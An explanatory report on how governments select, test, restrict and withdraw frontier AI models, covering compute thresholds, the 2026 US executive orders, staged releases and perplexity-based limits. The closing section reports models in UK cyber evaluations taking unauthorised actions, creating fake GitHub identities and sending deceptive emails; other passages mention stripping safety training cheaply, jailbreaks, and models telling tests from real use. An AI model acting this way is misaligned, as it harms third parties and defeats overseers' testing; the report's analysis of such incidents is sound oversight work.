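# How governments oversee the release, monitoring and withdrawal of advanced AI models

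## What governments oversee and the powers they use

Governments oversee frontier AI by testing the most capable models, setting conditions on who may use them, collecting reports of harm and, on rare occasions, ordering a company to take a model offline. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The same model can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and operate a computer, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. Some laws define frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and others by what the model can do. Both definitions cover only a small group of models, because few companies can afford to develop one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose more than 100 contributing experts include nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies, put the cost of developing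 a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Weights and access

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The model is a neural network, which passes information through layers of connected nodes, and the weights are the strengths of those connections. Training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, so they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model without the help or knowledge of the developer (the company that trained it).

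With API access, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The customer's software sends requests over the internet and receives answers. The provider can monitor the traffic, close an account, tighten a filter for every user at once, or switch the model off worldwide within a day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic switched off two models this way after a US government order on June 12, 2026.

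Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Companies also release models in other ways. Some offer only a chatbot app, some let API customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), and a few publish the training code and data along with the weights. "Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source". Meta's Llama models are open-weight, but most specialists do not count them as open source because they come with restrictive licences and without their training code.

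How a developer releases a model determines what a government can later undo. The host of a closed model can push a fix to every user, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a file, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. Safeguards, meaning the training, filters and account checks that keep a model from helping with harmful tasks, are also easier to remove once the weights are public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Developers also lose track of copies as they spread, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) tells companies to weigh this limit on monitoring before they publish.

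Whether governments should restrict open weights remains unsettled. Open release lets people who could never afford to train a model adapt one to a minority language or a medical clinic, lets outside researchers look for flaws, and lets users keep private data on their own machines. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and act if they became more dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since said that while closed models lead in hacking ability, defenders with access to them have time to fix their systems before models with similar abilities can be downloaded. Theft of closed models' weights could shorten that time. The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed public case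 of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

### The powers, from weakest to strongest

A government's powers over a model differ most in what happens to a company that refuses. Under a voluntary agreement, a company promises something that no statute requires, such as letting officials try a model early, and refusing has no legal consequences. Such promises can still become standards that companies are expected to meet. The law firm Lathrop GPM thought the voluntary testing scheme that Washington set up in June 2026 might become a "de facto" compliance standard, and McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* raised the prospect of a "standard of care", the level of caution that courts expect of any responsible firm.

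A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish or hand over information, such as a safety plan, test results, or an incident report (a notice that a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm). It gives the authority no say over the release. Testing goes further because officials or outside experts examine the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. Depending on the law, a developer may be free to ignore a bad result or may need a good one before it can sell the model. Tests also have technical limits that changing the law cannot fix. The International AI Safety Report found that performance before release does not reliably predict what happens in real use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

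A licence requirement shifts the burden to the company, which may not act until the government approves, so delay alone can block a release. The United States has no general licence for releasing AI models, and the June 2 executive order states that it does not authorise one. It does have export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods or technology go to a foreign country or person. These controls also apply within the United States, because the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export (a "deemed export"). The Commerce Department can impose the licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter.

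Governments impose fines after a breach, and fines deter a company only if they are large compared with what it could earn by breaking the rule. An order to stop takes effect immediately and requires the developer to suspend or withdraw a model. It is the only power discussed here that can end an ongoing harm, provided the weights are still on servers that somebody can switch off.

### A model's life and where each power applies

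Training starts with collecting and cleaning data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to train the network on billions or trillions of examples. Post-training refines the model for use by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developers alternate between this step and internal tests until the model meets their specifications. Every later stage is a form of deployment, even if the public never sees it.

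| Stage | What happens | Powers that can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer produces the weights on large clusters of chips | Export licences for the chips; duties to notify authorities of very large models |
| Use inside the company | Staff and the company's own AI agents work with the model | Disclosure duties, where a law covers internal use; voluntary access for testers |
| Limited release | Selected customers get access | Testing; agreements on who the customers are; export licences if some are foreign |
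| General release | Anyone can buy API access or download the weights | Published safety documents; incident reports; fines for breaches |
| Modification | The developer updates the model, or outsiders fine-tune it | Renewed testing; further incident reports |
| Withdrawal | The developer or a government ends access | Orders to stop; conditions for the model's return |

Outsiders know least about the stage when a model is used inside the company. This stage matters more than it once did because developers now give AI systems major parts of their own safety and oversight work, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observed. Its research priorities include infrastructure to alert outside authorities when internal use crosses a regulatory threshold. If a government steps in only at release, the model may already have been doing consequential work for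 months.

Limited release gives an overseer more room to act, because the developer can still name every customer while getting feedback from real users. Modification makes oversight harder because developers keep updating a model after release, so the version in use in autumn may not be the one that officials tested in spring. Models also do not always move forward through the stages. Notices on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describe one product line that was released to a small group of vetted partners, became unavailable for a period, and was then restored for a set of US organisations after the government approved it.

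### The main bodies

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It looks mainly at cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides from classified tests which models have cyber abilities serious enough to fall under the June 2 order.
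- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government and publishes many of its findings.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, vets generative AI services before companies offer them to the Chinese public. The Ministry of Commerce handles China's controls on technology exports.
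- US states, California and New York in particular, have passed their own laws on frontier models.

CAISI's position has been unsteady. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and by October 2026 it had a new official name, given on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. That month the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a tiny office that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By then its staff were reporting informally to the White House. Companies and foreign governments take test results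 seriously partly because the tester has no stake in the outcome, and that independence is harder to maintain when the tester answers to the president's staff.

### From the 2023 commitments to Mythos Preview

American policy began in July 2023, when the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to test their models before release and share information about risks. That October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department set up a US AI Safety Institute to run its own tests.

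President Trump revoked the Biden order on January 20, 2025, and three days later told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In June the Commerce Department renamed the Safety Institute CAISI. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that national security had served as a cover for regulation and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." In July the administration released an action plan in which it promised to cut "red tape and onerous regulation". In December Trump issued an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made some federal funding conditional on states having no AI laws he considered onerous.

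The government's approach in this period can fairly be called hands-off. It dropped the duty to disclose but kept an office with expertise in testing. The Commerce Department left the office, renamed CAISI, inside the standards agency and had it work with other parts of the department, including BIS.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that in a few weeks of use the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had run five million times without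 detecting the flaw. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could find and patch flaws before attackers had similar tools. Only organisations on an allow-list could use the model on Amazon's cloud service, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

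Outside tests gave a basis for the alarm about Claude Mythos Preview, though they also found limits. These tests count for more than the company's own claims, because a company has commercial reasons to call its product formidable. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden target, and significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, an account of the same tests, noted that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development, the step that turns a known flaw into a working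 attack.

Anthropic had been briefing US officials on the offensive and defensive abilities of its Mythos model, and the subject returned to the White House within weeks. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, named Mythos as part of the inspiration for an AI safety order that the president first backed away from. On June 2 he signed one that invites developers to submit their most cyber-capable models for government review before release. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) had already accused the administration in May of rebuilding, more sloppily, what it had torn down. By late June some of the AI executives who had supported deregulation were calling the administration's improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report that Constantin (2026)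 summarised in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*. They objected largely to the lack of settled rules.

### The overseer's tasks in order

An authority must first decide which models the rules cover, because all later duties apply to those models. Testing before release comes next. For an open-weight model, this is the last chance to keep the weights off the internet if the results are bad. Governments also limit foreign access to chips, cloud computing and the models themselves, and some of these limits apply before training begins. Once people are using a model, the authority needs to hear about incidents, have auditors check whether the company does what it says, and penalise the company if it does not. Stopping a model is the last resort, and it requires legal power, a way to reach the copies, and an agreed test for letting the model return.

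## Choosing which models the rules cover

An authority that wants to oversee a few powerful models but not thousands of ordinary ones needs a test to tell them apart. Lawmakers have used training computation, company size and the model's measured abilities. Sometimes officials name a specific model instead.

| Rule | Which models | Which companies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, or named by the Commission | Any size | In force |
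| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Any size, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 FLOP | Any size, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US order of June 2, 2026 | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Developers that choose to take part | Voluntary |

### Training compute

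Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must meet the Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose and that its developer therefore has lighter duties, such as technical documentation.

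California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's main threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and modifications as well as the first training run, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York uses the same figure, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's.

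Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because developers must plan how much compute they will use before training starts. Developers therefore know in advance whether the rules will apply, and the authority can learn about a model before anyone uses it. Computing is also expensive, so a high threshold excludes universities and most start-ups without the need for an exemption.

A rule of thumb gives the approximate total:

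FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that it processes in training. For each token, the network uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working back through the network to calculate how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six. Many large models use only some of their weights to process each token, so for these models the formula counts only those weights, called the active parameters.

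For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2×10^11) × (3×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU threshold but about a third of California's, so the EU presumes the model poses systemic risk, while California does not count it as a frontier model.

Suppose the company has this model write many answers and explanations, then uses them to train a smaller model with 3×10^10 parameters and 10^13 tokens. Training the smaller model takes 6 × 3×10^10 × 10^13 = 1.8×10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds but enough for the EU's lighter duties to apply. Through this technique, called distillation, the smaller model can gain much of the larger one's skill with a twentieth of the computation.

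The AI Act's recitals partly account for distillation by adding the computation spent on generating synthetic training data to the total. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the larger model would use 2 × 2×10^11 × 10^13 = 4×10^24 FLOP to produce all the training text. The sum, 5.8×10^24 FLOP, is still below the EU threshold. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a clause that addressed distillation more directly. As first signed, the New York law covered models with computing costs above $5 million if they had similar abilities to a larger model. The amended definition in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) has only the 10^26 threshold.

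Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks many times and the developer rewards the better attempts, makes training compute a less informative measure. Generating each token of an attempt takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six more. If the 200-billion-parameter model above generated 5×10^12 tokens of attempts and trained on all of them, it would use another 8×10^24 FLOP, for a total of 4.4×10^25. A carefully written law can include those operations, as SB 53 does. But the total counts each operation equally, even though one used to practise programming problems may add far more ability than one used to train on web pages.

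Computation at the time of use does not count toward the total, though many models now reason at length before answering. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 200 billion parameters uses about 2×10^14 FLOP on a 500-token answer and 4×10^16 on one that takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The second answer takes 200 times as much computation and may solve a problem that the first does not, yet the training total is the same. A customer willing to pay for longer reasoning can therefore get more out of a model below the threshold than its developer did when testing it with less computation.

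In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Some of these models advanced the frontier, which showed that training compute no longer closely matched ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outside estimates had been much higher. Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

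On those numbers, most 2026 releases from Anthropic, a leading developer, fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic did not list which ones. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above the threshold and that several versions of the mid-sized Opus were below it. One model above 10^26 operations makes the company a frontier developer under SB 53, but it must publish a report at release only for models above that threshold. The EU's lower threshold would cover any of these models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

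### Company size

A revenue threshold is easy to check because companies already keep audited accounts, and it puts the heaviest paperwork on firms that can afford compliance staff. In California and New York, anyone who trains a frontier model has some duties, and those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year have more. New York's original threshold was $100 million in total spending on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this test with one identical to California's.

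The weakness of a revenue threshold is that it doesn't measure what a model can do. A well-funded laboratory with few customers can train a system as capable as a market leader's and face fewer obligations. This mismatch is greatest for a company that releases its weights for free. Politics also influences where the threshold is set. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the legislators behind SB 53 raised its revenue threshold during the bill's passage in response to opponents.

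Spending on training is a compromise between the two measures. A Michigan proposal, House Bill 4668, has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The Foundation worries that if five or ten more states adopt their own definitions, developers will struggle to follow the differing rules. A fixed dollar threshold also exempts more capable models each year unless it is lowered, because better chips and training methods let developers build stronger models for the same money.

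### Measured capability and named models

The June 2 order selects models by their capabilities. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a group of agencies led by the NSA had 60 days to build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the deadline as August 1.

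A capability test handles cases that a compute threshold gets wrong. It covers a small distilled model that can break into hospital networks, but not a huge model that cannot. Keeping the test secret is also useful, because a published benchmark would give attackers a list of useful skills and let developers train their models for the test.

This approach has several disadvantages. Officials can only measure a model that already exists, so a company learns whether its model is covered after paying to build it, and may have been using it internally for weeks. The score also depends on how hard the testers try and what tools they give the model. Because the benchmark is classified, most outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that would help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.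 And since participation is voluntary, a developer can avoid designation by not submitting its model.

Designation also gives the government a lot of discretion. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order gives the government a role in deciding which models need special treatment and which "trusted partners" get early access, but sets no criteria for choosing those partners.

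Naming a model directly is the fastest method and needs no general threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on grounds that include its benchmark results, its number of parameters and whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The US order of June 12 likewise applied to two particular models. The developer of a named model knows that the rules cover that model, but other companies have little idea what would lead to theirs being named, and an official has to decide again whenever the developer releases a successor.

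China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model. They do not cover systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

### When a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility

Thousands of companies adapt models that they did not train, and treating each of them as a frontier developer would create more paperwork than an authority could handle. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model using more than a third of the compute that went into the original becomes its provider, the AI Act's term for the legally responsible party. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 for other general-purpose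 models. The new provider takes on the full set of duties if the model has systemic risk, but otherwise has to document only its own changes. When the original developer updates its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, so the developer remains responsible for it.

For the 3.6×10^25 FLOP model above, the one-third threshold is 1.2×10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning that model on ten billion tokens, a large amount for a business customer, takes 6 × 2×10^11 × 10^10 = 1.2×10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold. The rule therefore doesn't cover ordinary customers. It also doesn't cover anyone who strips out a model's safeguards, because doing so takes very little compute, as the Llama 2 experiment showed.

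American lawmakers have tried other criteria. SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model once the fine-tuning reached 3×10^25 operations, according to a California Assembly analysis. SB 53 dropped that separate threshold and defines a frontier developer by the computation the developer itself has used or intends to use. In New York, companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

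### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) comparing developers by what their training achieves, measured by perplexity, instead of by what it consumes. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better predictions. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Developers take the measurement after pre-training, before reinforcement learning begins.

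Pachocki suggested "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone he offered was a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting transformative new abilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. The limits would be an agreement between companies, but a government looking to replace FLOP could use the same measurements.

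Perplexity's main advantage over compute is that it reflects better training methods. If a company finds a way to get the same result with a third of the computation, its FLOP total falls but the model's perplexity does not change. For this reason, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing than compute.

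On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main evidence came from OpenAI's models. Faisal reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference in scores. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

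The scores come from Anthropic, a competitor, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's published curve shows little change in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose over time at 52% of the speed of the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

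Kaplan also thought the measure easy to game. According to 凤凰网's account of his argument, a company could change how it trains a model to make its loss look worse without weakening it, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model built never to produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, and because −log(0) is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite too. An auditor would spot that trick, but catching subtler versions would require reading the training code and data, and perhaps briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities.

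Even honest developers produce figures that are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Scoring models per character on a common set of texts would remove that distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble one fairly easily.

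Kaplan also worried that limiting only pre-training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues accept most of these objections but still favour the proposal, because a limit that slows some progress is better than none and companies could add to it later. That is a reasonable argument for a voluntary pact whose members want it to work. Ease of gaming matters more for a legal threshold, which has to work even when companies would rather not be covered. Kaplan would track loss alongside a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a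 measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions would cover what perplexity misses, but they bring back the difficulties of capability testing.

### How a badly chosen line shows itself

The first sign that a compute threshold is too high to capture the frontier is that models leading the public rankings are missing from the list of covered models, as Anthropic's disclosure implies is the case in California. An authority can check for this every few months, but only if developers also report the compute of models below the threshold. California's gap came to light because a company voluntarily published the information.

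Harm from something outside the rules can also suggest that the threshold is wrong, but only after the damage has happened. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 had not applied to a hack involving OpenAI, and that State Senator Scott Wiener considered the narrowing of the law a mistake. Such a case needs careful study before anyone moves the threshold, because the gap may be in the law's list of reportable harms rather than its definition of a model.

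If training runs cluster just under the limit, or spending shifts to a stage that the rule does not count, this suggests that companies are designing around the rule. If the limit is too low, officials spend their time on files about models that nobody considers dangerous. The authority should also check whether the rule ranks models correctly. A limit can stop the weaker of two models and let the stronger one through, as GPT-4.5 and o3 show, and raising or lowering it would not fix that.

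California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes so that they still apply to models and developers at the frontier. The department can only recommend, so the legislature must pass another act to set a new threshold. In the EU, the Commission can itself change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

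## Testing models before release

Once an authority has decided which models its rules cover, it can ask to examine them before release. In the United States, the procedure comes from the executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns the defence of government computers, but one short section covers testing.

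### The steps in the June 2 order

President Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build the classified benchmark of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework around it. They had to consult the Commerce Department, where CAISI's testers work, but Commerce did not lead. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that the White House added the Commerce Secretary to the consultations only after the May draft.

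Under the framework, a developer can take three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
2. It gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the company's secrets.
3. It works with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

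The government's 30-day review comes before partners get access, and the order sets no length for the partners' exclusive access. If that also lasted 30 days, the public would wait 60 days from the start of the government's review. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing time for the review in their release schedules. The May draft had given the government up to 90 days, according to BGR, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

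The benchmark determines whether a model is capable enough to be reviewed. The order has no standard for deciding whether a reviewed model is safe enough to release, and no procedure for responding to a bad result. A developer could start releasing a model on day 31 even if officials raised concerns on day 30.

That was deliberate. The order's section on testing ends by disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston, quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. The disclaimer did not stop the government from acting against two of Anthropic's models ten days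 later.

A developer that disagrees with a designation can do little to contest it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the record is classified and the order defines no standard to base a challenge on. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a government review before the framework existed. The Information reported that on June 24 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy made the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

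The preview of GPT-5.6 began on June 26 with about 20 companies, whose names OpenAI gave to the government. Altman wrote to employees that officials were approving access one customer at a time, Quartz (2026) reported. After CAISI ran additional tests, the Commerce Department approved a general launch, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9. There were still no binding standards for releasing such models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay*. Outsiders could not tell what the government had required before approving GPT-5.6, or whether it would require the same of the next company.

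OpenAI published some evidence from its testing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Its testers tried Sol, the strongest version, on the Chromium and Firefox browsers. Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. The company also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. It wanted to use the preview to learn how often the safeguards interfered with legitimate work, which is hard to measure without real customers.

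Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI wrote that it had agreed because this looked like the best path to a wide release, but that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. No law penalised a refusal, but the government had forced a competitor's models offline less than two weeks before, and a company with a product to launch could reasonably worry that refusing would have consequences.

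In August a group of senators asked the administration to explain how officials decide that a model is risky enough to restrict. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

### The confidential framework of August

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and presented it on August 4 to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published September 9, reports that industry had sent back edits to a draft, but people at the meeting could not scan or photograph the final text, and companies have since relied largely on memory of it. Public information about the framework comes from leaks.

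According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026), a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's employees have limited access. Officials from various parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

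Testing a nearly finished model gives results that are more relevant to what customers will get, but it leaves little time to fix problems and misses any earlier use inside the company. Nolan (2026) noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that many earlier proposals had overlooked this internal use. The limits on employees' access address internal use only while the review lasts.

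The framework exempts open-weight models, although review before release matters most for them. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the meeting they were considering extending the framework to open models. As Nolan observed, the exemption also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American scheme would have little influence over Alibaba or DeepSeek.

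The June 2 order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. Even so, a White House official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Secrecy makes sense for the benchmark questions, but it is harder to see what harm would come from publishing the timetable, the rules for handling a submitted model or instructions for applying.

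The secrecy is hardest on companies that were not at the meeting, which must decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted this difficulty on the day of the meeting. Smaller and open-source labs described similar problems to Nolan. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved, and some companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Even the companies taking part lacked a usable definition of a new frontier model. One person told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling developers that they would know one when they were making it.

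In a September 9 letter released by the policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They argued that sharing the text only with the largest companies could help those companies entrench themselves, and that Congress needed to see it while writing its own AI law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed the letter, had already called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Nolan's report.

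### Britain and China

The UK AI Security Institute also tests by agreement and cannot block a release, but it publishes much more. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Using publicly available jailbreaks, both got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model, and the institutes published their results the following month, so customers and other governments could judge for themselves. But the UK institute needs the companies' goodwill to get the next model, which gives it a reason to soften its public criticism of them.

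Tests of dangerous abilities can also cause harm. Nolan reports that UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber evaluations in July 2026, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off key safeguards. It then built new network controls and real-time monitoring in response. Any authority would need both before running tests of this kind.

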